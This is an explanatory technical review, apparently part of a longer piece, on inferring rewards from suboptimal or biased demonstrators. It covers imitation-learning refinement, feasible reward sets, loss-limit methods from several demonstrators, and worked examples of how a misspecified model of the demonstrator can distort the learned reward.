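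This is the correct choice if the demonstrator is soft-optimal, because such a demonstrator favors turning left partly for the choice of two doors, which the intended reward does not reward. If the demonstrator usually turned left because left was better, the agent has reversed a good decision. A learned reward can therefore introduce an error that the demonstrator did not make, even when the cloned probabilities are exact.

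### What refinement can undo

Online refinement can correct an error in the initial reward only if the new data contain evidence of that error. In adversarial imitation learning, the new data are the agent's own trajectories, and the method still compares them with the original demonstrations.

Suppose the agent has learned to pick A over B every time, while the demonstrator picked A 80% of the time. Each update raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator did more often than the agent, which here is B. This can move the agent back towards the demonstrator's 80/20 split. It cannot move the agent past that split, so the demonstrator's bias remains, and any random mistakes the demonstrator made can return as well.

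Xu and colleagues checked whether refinement worked against pre-training in CoPT-AIL. Throughout online training, the two objectives would have changed the reward model in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The reward model also kept scoring expert data higher than the agent's data when training switched from one objective to the other. This stability is useful when the expert is good, but it would also help preserve any bias in the demonstrations, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge their method may inherit.

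### Refining a reward with the agent's own attempts

*PROGRESSOR*, by Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, first trains a reward model on expert videos and then refines it. Given an initial image, a current image and a goal image, the model predicts how much of the task is complete. The training labels rise evenly from the initial image to the goal, as they do for Robometer's successful recordings. The reward is higher when the model predicts more progress and is more confident in that prediction.

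A new agent soon reaches states the experts never visited, where the model may greatly overestimate the agent's progress. A technique called push-back counters this by training the model to predict only 90% of its current estimate for the agent's images, while training on the expert videos continues. If each update reached its target, a mistaken estimate of 0.8 would fall to 0.28 after ten updates. The estimate for an image that also appears in the expert videos would fall less, because training on the expert label raises it again.

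Ayalew and colleagues tested this on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 100 demonstrations of each task from a scripted expert. Push-back substantially improved results on difficult tasks such as opening a door and using a hammer. But on a task where the arm had to reach a target, the agent's return fell as training continued, and it fell less without push-back. The researchers suggest that the agent had become almost as good as the expert while the model continued to reduce the reward for its behaviour. Pan and colleagues stopped relabelling their demonstrations to avoid a similar problem.

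Push-back also cannot detect when an agent improves on the expert. If every expert video shows the long road, the frames along that road keep their progress labels. An agent that tries the short road produces unfamiliar images, and push-back lowers their estimated progress, so refinement discourages the behaviour that would have corrected the bias toward the long road.

The *PROGRESSOR* experiments do not test this case, because the refined rewards came from experts that completed the task. In a separate test on a real robot arm, half of the 40 demonstrations for each task were failures, such as missing a drawer handle by a few centimetres. The researchers froze a reward trained on kitchen videos and used it to give more weight to promising steps when imitating the demonstrations. On average, this worked better than the other reward models they tried or weighting every step equally. The frozen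 reward helped separate failed attempts from successful ones, which is different from finding a flaw that the successful attempts share.

### Correcting a poor start with the true reward

Refinement can undo much more when the agent receives the true reward online. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a large language model write a program that plays a simple grid game. The player has to fetch a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. To create flawed demonstrations, they replaced one or two of the program's skills, such as walking to the door, with random actions.

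One experiment compared two ways of using the program's behaviour to give a new agent a head start. The direct warm start trained the agent's action values on the moves the program made in successful games. The value warm start cloned the program, let the clone play, and trained a network to predict the clone's eventual return from each observation. Every action available at that observation then received the predicted return as its initial value. This agent therefore started with an estimate of which situations were promising, but no preference for the program's moves.

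When one skill was damaged, agents with the direct warm start began well because they reproduced the program's behaviour. Their returns then fell almost to zero between 500,000 and one million steps and recovered to about 0.4 to 0.7 by two million. Agents with the value warm start began near zero, but most reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Agents with no help from the program stayed near zero throughout.

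The size of the benefit depended on which skill was damaged. When the program moved at random instead of going to the box, it earned about 0.2 on its own. The agent learned from this program much more slowly, but eventually far outperformed it. The comparison also doesn't show exactly why the value warm start worked better, because the direct method discarded failed games and updated its estimates a few steps at a time, while the value method kept every game and used complete returns.

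The value warm start changes the agent's initial prediction of future reward, but the environment still supplies the true reward for completing the task, so this is not a form of reward pre-training. When the prediction is wrong, the agent's experience contradicts it. If a biased learned reward had replaced the true one, training would have made the agent's predictions agree with the bias. Kadkol and Wong also damaged the skills with random actions, so their results show recovery from missing or unreliable skills, not from a systematic preference for the wrong action.

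### When people can correct the reward

Human feedback can provide independent evidence when no true reward is available, but only about behaviour that people see. Suppose a driver takes the long road 80% of the time because of a mistaken belief, and designers use the log-probabilities of those choices as the initial reward. An agent trained on this reward with an entropy weight of 0.2 takes the short road about once in 1,000 trips, so people would rarely see that choice and be able to give feedback on it.

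The designers then ask people for 48 comparisons, the budget for the cart task in the SDP study. If each comparison shows two new trips, people see 96 trips, and there is about a 9% chance that at least one uses the short road. If the designers had taken the trips from the cloned policy before training it on the reward, about 19 of the 96 would have used the short road. Someone who knew the road was open could then have ranked those trips higher.

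## What imperfect behaviour can and cannot reveal about the goal

Without outside information, such as knowing that the short road is open, even recordings of a flawless demonstrator fit many rewards. If the demonstrator may also make any kind of mistake, the recordings fit every reward, so the designers have to assume something about the demonstrator to rule any out.

### Many rewards fit perfect behaviour

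Suppose a demonstrator in the rug task always takes the detour. The learner is given that she chooses optimally, along with the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for each move, so it only has to infer the rug penalty c. The straight route has a return of 10 − 4 − 2c = 6 − 2c and the detour has a return of 4, so the detour is optimal whenever c is at least 1. Penalties of 1, 3 and 300 all fit the recordings. If the learner were given nothing about the reward, a reward of zero everywhere would also fit, because every route would be optimal.

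The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, describe its members with a formula that Metelli and colleagues derived in 2021:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

Here V assigns a number to each state, and ζ (zeta) is the loss from taking an action. ζ is 0 for actions the expert takes, and 0 or positive for actions she never takes. The V terms are potential-based shaping, so they do not change how policies compare. But the size of ζ matters, and the expert's behaviour does not reveal it. If a wall lengthens the detour to eight moves, the detour's return falls to 2, and it remains the better route only if c is at least 2. A learner that settled on c = 1.5 would then cross the rug, although the intended penalty is 3.

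Watching the same expert in more environments narrows the possible values of c. If she still takes the eight-move detour, c must be at least 2, and if she refuses a twelve-move one, c can be at most 4.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observing the demonstrator in more environments does not help if the demonstrator may be irrational. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observed policy is p(R).

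They then assume that the learner already knows the whole policy (what the person would do in every possible state), so any remaining ambiguity is not due to a shortage of data.

For any reward and any policy, there is a planner that produces the policy from the reward, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. A learner therefore cannot rule out any reward from behaviour alone unless it assumes something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show the consequence for a robot that tries to help. Whatever policy the robot adopts, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

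Opposite goals can also fit the same behaviour equally well. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If p maximises reward, −p minimises it. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour as (p, R). For example, a person who avoids the rug may want it clean and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want to walk on it and be perfectly bad at doing so.

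Armstrong and Mindermann give a less artificial example from poker. Alice has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one unlikely pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but calling is a sensible choice in both cases given what Alice believes.

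### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When many explanations fit, a natural response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They construct three pairs that fit any policy and that nobody would accept as an account of a person's goals:

- a planner that always produces the observed behaviour, with a reward of zero everywhere
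- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else.

A program for any of the three artificial pairs needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Any other pair that fits must also reproduce the behaviour when its planner is applied to its reward, so its program cannot be much shorter. The three artificial pairs are therefore close to the simplest that fit. Adding two minus signs to a pair takes few extra symbols, so simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite.

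The final premise is that a reasonable pair, one that matches human judgements about rationality, is more complex than the artificial ones. Such a pair has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person may change their mind when a question is phrased differently.

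This premise is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture. Human behaviour is complex, so the shortest program that reproduces it might include something like the person's real planner and reward. Even then, the right goal would be simpler than its opposite only by the few symbols needed for the minus signs.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not fix the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the artificial pairs can stay simple even when the measure includes running time. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but it would still allow mixtures that use one artificial pair in some states and another in others.

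### How much has to be assumed

Armstrong and Mindermann think the task may still be possible. People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would settle the rest. For example, seeing Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would reveal whether she wants to win, provided she has the same goal in both games and plays sensibly when she knows the outcome.

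One modest assumption is that the demonstrator's return under the intended reward falls short of the best possible return by no more than a stated amount, whatever kind of errors she makes. If that amount is small enough, the assumption excludes the pair with the −1 reward, under which she does as badly as possible at every step. It does not exclude the reward of 1 for doing what she does, because her behaviour is optimal under that reward. However, a second demonstrator who behaves differently can exclude it, because he would do badly under a reward for copying her. Adding more demonstrators cannot exclude the zero reward, since every behaviour is optimal under it.

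### Combining limits from several demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) turns this assumption into a method. Each demonstrator has a declared limit ε on their loss, which is the best possible return minus the demonstrator's return. The method excludes a candidate reward if any demonstrator's loss under it would exceed their limit. The remaining rewards form the group's feasible reward set.

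To give the limits a fixed scale, Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. A policy's return is the sum of these rewards, each weighted by the share of discounted time the policy spends on that pair. Returns and losses therefore lie between 0 and 1.

Consider a task with one state and three actions, whose rewards (r₁, r₂, r₃) sum to 1. The intended reward is (1, 0, 0), so action 1 is best. Ana splits her choices evenly between actions 1 and 2, and Ben splits his between actions 1 and 3. Each has a return of 0.5 and a loss of 0.5, so a declared loss limit of 0.5 holds for both.

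Ana's limit alone excludes some rewards but not the worst ones. Under the reward (0, 1, 0), her return and loss are both 0.5, which is within her limit. Action 1 earns nothing under this reward, so its worst-case loss over the surviving rewards is 1. Ana's limit does restrict how high the reward for action 3 can be. If action 3 is best, her loss is r₃ − (1 − r₃)/2, which stays within 0.5 only if r₃ is at most 2/3.

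Ben's limit caps r₂ at 2/3 in the same way. He earns nothing under (0, 1, 0), so his loss would be 1, which rules out that reward. With both limits, no wrong action can be worth more than 2/3, so the worst-case loss of action 1 falls from 1 to 2/3. That loss occurs under (0, 2/3, 1/3), where Ana's loss is 1/3 and Ben's is exactly 0.5.

Neither person is close to optimal, but their choices together exclude more rewards than Ana's alone. Many rewards remain, including some that favour a wrong action and the flat reward (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which favours none. From these, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy known to be worse, such as random choice. On average, the demonstrators here pick action 1 half the time and each other action a quarter of the time, while random choice picks each action a third of the time. Their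 lead is therefore r₁/6 − r₂/12 − r₃/12, which is largest at (1, 0, 0), the intended reward.

The limits restrict which rewards this last step can choose. Among the rewards they allow, it still favours whatever the demonstrators do more often than the baseline, much as a contrast method does.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kim and colleagues prove three main results, all on the assumption that the declared limits are true.

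**Theorem 3.5** gives a condition under which a new demonstrator is certain to exclude at least one more reward:

new demonstrator's limit < α / n

Here n is the number of state-action combinations that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside them. The proof uses a reward that is equal on all n combinations and zero elsewhere. Every earlier demonstrator is optimal under this reward, but the new one loses α / n. In the example, Ana visited two actions and Ben spends half his time on a third, so the condition requires Ben's limit to be below 0.25. His limit is 0.5, but his behaviour still rules out some rewards because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The exact requirement is that his limit is smaller than his largest loss under any reward that the earlier demonstrations have not ruled out. That loss is 1 in this example.

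**Theorem 3.6** bounds the worst-case loss of the best policy when some demonstrator, or a weighted average of several, is close to it. The bound is the distance between their behaviour and the best policy's, plus their limit. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the time spent on each combination. For a demonstrator who picks the better of two actions 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. For Ana and Ben, it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is useless because a loss cannot exceed 1.

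Theorem 3.7 holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. It uses the fact that a demonstrator's loss under any reward is the loss of the truly best policy plus the demonstrator's shortfall relative to that policy. A wrong reward is ruled out if this sum exceeds the demonstrator's limit.

The theorem guarantees a worst-case loss of at most δ if the following holds for every reward under which the best policy loses more than δ. There must be some demonstrator, and some reference reward that makes the best policy optimal, such that

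- the demonstrator's loss under the reference reward is within their limit, and no more than δ below it
- the demonstrator's shortfall relative to the best policy is larger under the wrong reward than under the reference reward.

For example, suppose δ is 0.2 and the limit is 0.5. The demonstrator's loss under the reference reward is then at least 0.3. Under the wrong reward, the shortfall is more than 0.3 and the best policy's loss is more than 0.2, so the total is more than 0.5 and the limit excludes that reward.

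The condition is hard to meet. Under (0, 1, 0), action 1 earns nothing, so no demonstrator can earn less. The condition therefore fails for every δ below 1, even though Ben's limit excludes that reward. The same problem arises in larger tasks when the reward is entirely on one action that the best policy never takes, so the theorem cannot guarantee a loss smaller than the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such an action. The theorem does show how varied demonstrators can make up for the lack of a good one, but the drop to 2/3 in the example comes from direct calculation.

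### How likelihood and ranking can go wrong

Proposition 3.9 considers two alternative methods, a likelihood method that sets each demonstrator's β from the declared limit and a ranking method like T-REX. Kim and colleagues construct datasets for which the bound in Theorem 3.6 is as small as desired, but the reward each method learns still gives the best policy a large loss.

The likelihood example has two actions, and action 1 is better. One good demonstrator picks action 1 99% of the time and has a limit of 0.01. Several poor demonstrators always pick action 2 and have a limit of 1. If every β is 1, two poor demonstrators are enough for the likelihood method to score action 2 about 0.71 higher than action 1. Giving the good demonstrator a larger β only raises the number of poor demonstrators needed. If its β is 5, 13 of them are enough to put action 2 ahead by more than 0.5. The poor demonstrators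 don't affect the feasible-set method, because a limit of 1 rules out no rewards. The good demonstrator's limit ensures that action 1 is at most about 0.01 worse than action 2 under any reward that remains.

This example does not cover every likelihood method, because it fixes the β values in advance. Beliaev and Pedarsani instead estimate each person's precision from the recordings.

The ranking example has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always picks action 1, the best. Two nearly always pick action 2, and the last always picks action 3. The ranking contains only three comparisons, which correctly place each of the first three demonstrators above the last. Two of these comparisons mainly favour action 2, and the rewards have to sum to 1, so the method puts the whole reward on action 2. Action 1 therefore has a loss of 1.

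The failure depends on which comparisons are missing. If someone also ranks the best demonstrator above each of the two who favour action 2, the same method assigns all the reward to action 1. The proposition therefore shows that a correct ranking can still mislead the method, but not that this is common.

### Tests on a grid and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested the feasible-set method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts to the goal. A demonstrator who does not know about a portal takes the best ordinary route. They recorded 100 trajectories from each demonstrator, set a limit of 0.1 for each, and averaged the results over 20 random maps. They measured the loss of the truly best policy under the learned reward, so lower is better.

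| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knows one more portal | Likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The case in which each demonstrator knows a different portal is more informative. With 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal, so the right action is rare at every portal, and the likelihood method hardly improves as demonstrators are added. The feasible-set method does improve, but for each portal it needs at least one demonstrator who gets it right.

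A flat reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, because no policy loses anything under it. The rule for choosing among the surviving rewards avoids flat ones, but a low score still does not show how well a new policy trained on the learned reward would perform.

The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer lists between one and five calls to tools such as add or multiply. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions, then tested whether it scored a correct answer higher than an answer with one wrong tool name.

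The feasible-set method chose the correct answer 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The likelihood method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward. With all five demonstrators, four out of five examples of any step contain the placeholder, so the likelihood method learns to favour it.

The feasible-set method also had an advantage unrelated to the limits, because every tool name in its baseline answers was the placeholder. The correct tool appears in a fifth of the demonstrations of a step and never in the baseline, so the contrast between them favours the correct tool even without the limits. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from this contrast and how much from the limits.

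### When a declared limit is false

If a demonstrator is worse than declared, the method may exclude the intended reward, so the theorems do not apply. The effect is easy to calculate for Ana and Ben, whose true loss is 0.5.

| Limit declared for both | Worst-case loss of action 1 | Largest possible lead of action 1 over both other actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
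| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limits above 0.5 are true but exclude fewer rewards. Limits below 0.5 are false. They appear to help because the worst-case loss keeps falling, but they also reduce the lead that action 1 can have over the other actions. A limit of 0.1 excludes the intended reward (1, 0, 0), and under every reward that remains, Ana's and Ben's mistakes lose little reward. At 0, only the flat reward remains, so action 1 has no loss simply because all the actions have the same reward.

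A false limit does more damage when the demonstrator makes the same mistake every time. If someone always picks action 2 when action 1 is better, and the designers declare a limit of 0, every surviving reward rates action 2 at least as high as any other action. The learned reward then either rates the two actions equally or favours action 2, as the demonstrator did.

The designers also cannot detect false limits by checking for a contradiction. The flat reward satisfies every limit, so the feasible set is never empty, even if two people who behave in opposite ways both have a declared limit of 0.

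### Adding an optimal expert

Poiani and colleagues have more information than Kim and colleagues because they know that one of their experts is optimal. That expert shows which actions are best, and the suboptimal experts, whose shortfall also has a stated limit, help show how much worse the alternatives are.

In the rug task, an optimal expert who takes the detour shows only that c is at least 1. Suppose another person always crosses the rug, and the designers know that he loses at most 6 by doing so. His loss is 4 − (6 − 2c) = 2c − 2, so c is at most 4. The penalty therefore lies between 1 and 4, which includes the intended value of 3. If the designers wrongly set the limit on his loss at 2, c can be at most 2. The inferred penalty is then too small, but the detour is still the best route in this environment. With an optimal expert, a false limit distorts the inferred trade-offs but does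 not reverse the choices that the expert demonstrated.

The general formula caps ζ, the loss from an action that the optimal expert avoids:

ζ(s, a) ≤ (expert's limit) / (expected discounted visits to s × probability of choosing a in s)

If a suboptimal expert is known to lose at most 0.5 in total compared with the optimal expert, their behaviour limits how bad each of their actions can be. For example, say they visit a state once on average and sometimes take an action there that the optimal expert never takes. That action loses at most 1 each time if they choose it half the time, and at most 5 if they choose it one time in ten. A suboptimal expert is therefore most informative when they often do something the optimal expert never does and their total loss is known to be small. One who behaves exactly like the optimal expert adds no information.

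The extra information also takes more data to estimate. Poiani and colleagues prove that the problem is always at least as hard as learning from the optimal expert alone, and can be much harder when the suboptimal experts choose their actions with low probability. Their analysis assumes that the learner can pick any state and ask what every expert would do there. Stored recordings do not allow this, so the sample sizes in these theorems do not apply directly to reward pre-training.

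### Who could know the limit

A limit refers to the intended reward, which is what the learner is trying to find, so it has to come from somewhere other than the recordings. A later version of the paper by Poiani and colleagues, *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives limits from knowledge of why an expert is suboptimal. One case is an expert who has the right goal but plans with a different discount factor γ′. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

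2 · |γ − γ′| / [(1 − γ) · (1 − γ′)]

If γ is 0.9, no policy can lose more than 10. The formula limits the loss of an expert with γ′ = 0.89 to about 1.8, which can exclude many rewards, but at γ′ = 0.8 the limit is 10, which excludes none. The formula therefore helps only when the expert's discount factor is known and close to γ.

Poiani and colleagues point out that a limit can be a crude overestimate, which makes it safer to declare but less useful. In Kim and colleagues' version, the scale of the reward also makes a sensible limit hard to choose. Their grid has 400 cells and five actions, so the reward is divided among 2,000 combinations of cell and action. A policy's return cannot exceed the largest single reward, so a limit of 0.1 can exclude only rewards that place more than a tenth of the total on one combination.

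When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But this requires a measure of performance that does not depend on the learned reward. If validation only tests how well the reward explains more recordings from the same people, it cannot reveal a mistake they all share.

A true limit on how far the demonstrators fall short of optimal may not correct a mistake they all share, either. Suppose every driver takes the long road because they all believe the short one is closed, when the short road is actually better by 0.4. A limit of 0.4 is then true, but it also allows every reward that favours the long road, since the drivers are optimal under those rewards. The rule that compares the drivers with random choice then selects a reward that gives value only to the long road.

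Poiani and colleagues also consider the opposite declaration, that an expert loses at least a certain amount. Declaring that the drivers lose at least 0.2 would exclude every reward that favours the long road. Someone could declare this only if they already knew that the drivers were making a mistake.

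## When the learner is wrong about how the demonstrator errs

Designers who do not know about the drivers' mistake usually assume that the drivers choose well apart from random slips. The learned reward may then favour the long road, and the agent trained on it may take that road too. This inheritance argument has four steps:

1. The demonstrator errs systematically.
2. The learner assumes that the demonstrator is optimal or errs only at random.
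3. The reward that best fits the recordings therefore treats the error as something the demonstrator wanted.
4. A policy that optimises this reward repeats the error.

There is good evidence that people err systematically. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites decades of research on biases such as myopia and over-optimism, including a finding that people underestimate the effect of inertia on a moving object. Learners also commonly make the assumption in step 2. According to Skalse and Abate, most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three models of behaviour: optimality, the Boltzmann rule or maximum causal entropy. Xu and colleagues use the last of these, in which the demonstrator also values keeping later choices random. It is harder to say how often a wrong model of the demonstrator leads to a harmful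 reward.

### When the fit has to copy the error

Skalse and Abate point out that for any policy that gives every action some chance, there is a reward under which the Boltzmann rule predicts that policy exactly. A learner that assumes this rule, with unlimited data and complete freedom in choosing the reward, therefore fits a biased demonstrator as well as an unbiased one, so the quality of the fit doesn't reveal the bias. Under the reward it finds, the demonstrator's most common action in each state is the best one. If that action is a mistake, a policy that optimises the reward repeats it.

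A bias makes the trained policy choose the wrong action only if it is large enough to change the demonstrator's most common action. In the earlier 80/20 example, a bias of 2 towards A outweighs B's true advantage of 0.61. With a bias of only 0.2, the demonstrator would pick B 60% of the time, and the learner would infer that B is better by 0.41. That estimate would be too low, but the trained policy would still choose B.

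The three models tolerate different errors.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies unchanged | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rule | Any, if every action has some chance and the best is the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics if the learned reward must have exactly the same optimal policies as the intended reward.

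These results apply when the learner can fit the behaviour exactly, but a simpler reward sometimes cannot reproduce an error. Suppose a demonstrator walks around the rug in nine rooms but crosses it in the tenth out of habit, and the detour is equally long in every room. A learner that gives each rug its own penalty infers that the tenth rug does not matter. A learner that uses one penalty for all ten sees a detour 90% of the time, so with β = 1 it infers an advantage of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 for the detour. It treats the crossings as slips, and its policy avoids every rug. If the demonstrator had crossed the rug by mistake in most of the rooms, the shared penalty would lead the policy to cross the other rugs too.

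### A tiny model error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues asked how accurate a model of the demonstrator has to be. They measured the model's error as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real action probabilities and those the model predicts for the same reward. They measured the reward's error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle. For any finite dataset, any assumed model and any positive limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible demonstrator who stays within that limit but for whom the squared reward error is more than half its maximum possible value. The recorded actions are the ones to which this demonstrator gives the highest probability density, so unlucky sampling does not explain the error.

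In their example, an action is any number from 0 to 1. Low actions earn more when the reward parameter θ is close to 0, and high actions earn more when it is close to 1. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but the demonstrator greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1, which multiplies the probability density there by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, the demonstrator still almost never acts within it, so the Boltzmann rule describes the behaviour almost perfectly.

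Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice. They start from a dataset and then construct a demonstrator whose bias affects exactly the recorded actions and not nearby ones. New recordings from the same demonstrator would almost never contain those actions, so the learner would probably detect its mistake.

### A condition that limits the damage

Their positive result assumes that the action probabilities are strongly log-concave. This means that if the logarithm of any action's probability is plotted against the reward parameter, the curve bends downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c. Roughly, an action that becomes less popular as the parameter rises cannot become more popular again as it rises further. Under this condition,

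average of (inferred parameter − true parameter)² ≤ (2 / c) · (model error)

Here the model error is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The bound leaves out sampling error because it assumes that a learner with the correct model would find the true parameter.

A learner with unlimited data picks the parameter that gives the recorded actions the highest average log-probability. That average exceeds the true parameter's by at most the model error, because no model can give the actions a higher average log-probability than the demonstrator's own probabilities do. Since the average log-probability has curvature of at least c, it is at least c · d² / 2 below its peak at any parameter a distance d away. So if the true parameter is a distance d from the learner's choice, c · d² / 2 cannot exceed the model error.

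In the 80/20 example, the learner prefers the wrong option even though its error is within the bound. The parameter is A's advantage over B, and its true value is −0.61. At that value, the Boltzmann rule predicts that the demonstrator picks A 35% of the time, but the real figure is 80%, which gives a model error of 0.42. If the advantage must lie between −1.39 and 1.39, c is 0.16, so the squared error can be at most 2 · 0.42 / 0.16 = 5.3, and the error at most 2.3. The actual error is 2. The bound guarantees the right choice only when the true gap between the options is larger than the error it allows, and here the gap is only 0.61.

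Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for particular biases. If the demonstrator plans with a discount factor γ* and the learner assumes γ, the model error is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ) · (1 − γ*)]

For two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the formula gives 4.4. That is about ten times the model error in the 80/20 example, where the learner already makes the wrong choice. The guarantee improves steadily as the two discount factors get closer, but it is weak until they are very close.

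Log-concavity can also fail in an ordinary task. In a three-by-three grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when θ is between 4 and 6.

Their simulations were more encouraging than these limits suggest. In three grids, a distant goal was worth 3, a nearer waypoint was worth 1, and every move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. Some demonstrators underestimated that chance and headed for the goal past dangerous lava. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint. The researchers also simulated players of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning to play. In both settings, the reward error grew gradually with the model error. However, the learner had to infer only one number, either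 the value of the goal or the position of the pad, which leaves little room for a strange reward to fit the data.

### Why the worst case looks so different

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, partly because they measure error differently. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies, where 0 means the same ranking, 1 the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 that the rewards are almost unrelated. They prove that under any continuous model, including the Boltzmann rule, rewards with almost opposite rankings can produce almost identical behaviour.

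For example, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 picks A 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if A is worse by 0.01, so a change of half a percentage point reverses the inferred ranking. The two rewards are only 0.02 apart by Hong and colleagues' measure, but as far apart as possible by Skalse and Abate's. The first measure can be small even when a preference is reversed, and the second gives a reversal the same weight however little the demonstrator cares about the choice. Requiring every reward to have some minimum size does not remove the problem, because a reward can consist mostly of potential-based shaping, which does not affect choices.

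Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong. Suppose a direct route gives a reward of 1, and a detour gives −180 on its first step and 200 on its second. With a discount factor of 0.90, the detour is worth −180 + 0.90 · 200 = 0, so the direct route is better. With a factor of 0.91, the detour is worth 2, so it is better. If the designers intend 0.91 but the demonstrator plans with 0.90, a learner that assumes 0.91 infers the wrong preference. Published estimates of how much people discount the future vary by far more than this 0.01 difference.

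But the reversal depends on two large rewards that almost cancel out. If the penalty for the detour were 1.8 and the reward were 2, the same change in the discount factor would add only 0.02 to the detour's value.

Wrong transition dynamics have a similar effect. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to move right might go straight or slide diagonally to either side, each a third of the time. A reward of 1 for all three outcomes averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. The two rewards fit recordings from the slippery floor equally well, but on a dry floor, where the robot always goes straight, the first encourages moving right and the second discourages it.

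Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so a single pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee even if most pairs are harmless. They suggest restricting the learner to likely rewards, such as simple ones, though this works only if the true reward is among them. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and for leaving open how often log-concavity holds.

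The two papers are therefore compatible. Without limits on the possible rewards, a small model error can do great damage, but in small tasks with simple rewards and natural biases, the damage grew gradually. Neither paper shows how often a person's bias exceeds the true gap between two options. A bias that large can reverse the learned preference even when the rewards are not contrived.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

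A learner could avoid step 2 of the inheritance argument by learning how the demonstrator plans. Shah and colleagues tested this with a neural network that takes a map and a reward and predicts the demonstrator's policy. Because the network learns from the demonstrator's behaviour, it can in principle reproduce a biased way of planning.

The researchers tried two versions. In one, the network learned from 7,000 grids whose rewards were known, then helped infer the rewards of 1,000 others. In the other, no rewards were known. The network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, and the program then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the demonstrator's policies in 8,000 grids.

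Both versions assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in similar tasks. The version with known rewards also requires someone to find out what the demonstrator wanted in thousands of cases, while the other requires the demonstrator to be close to optimal.

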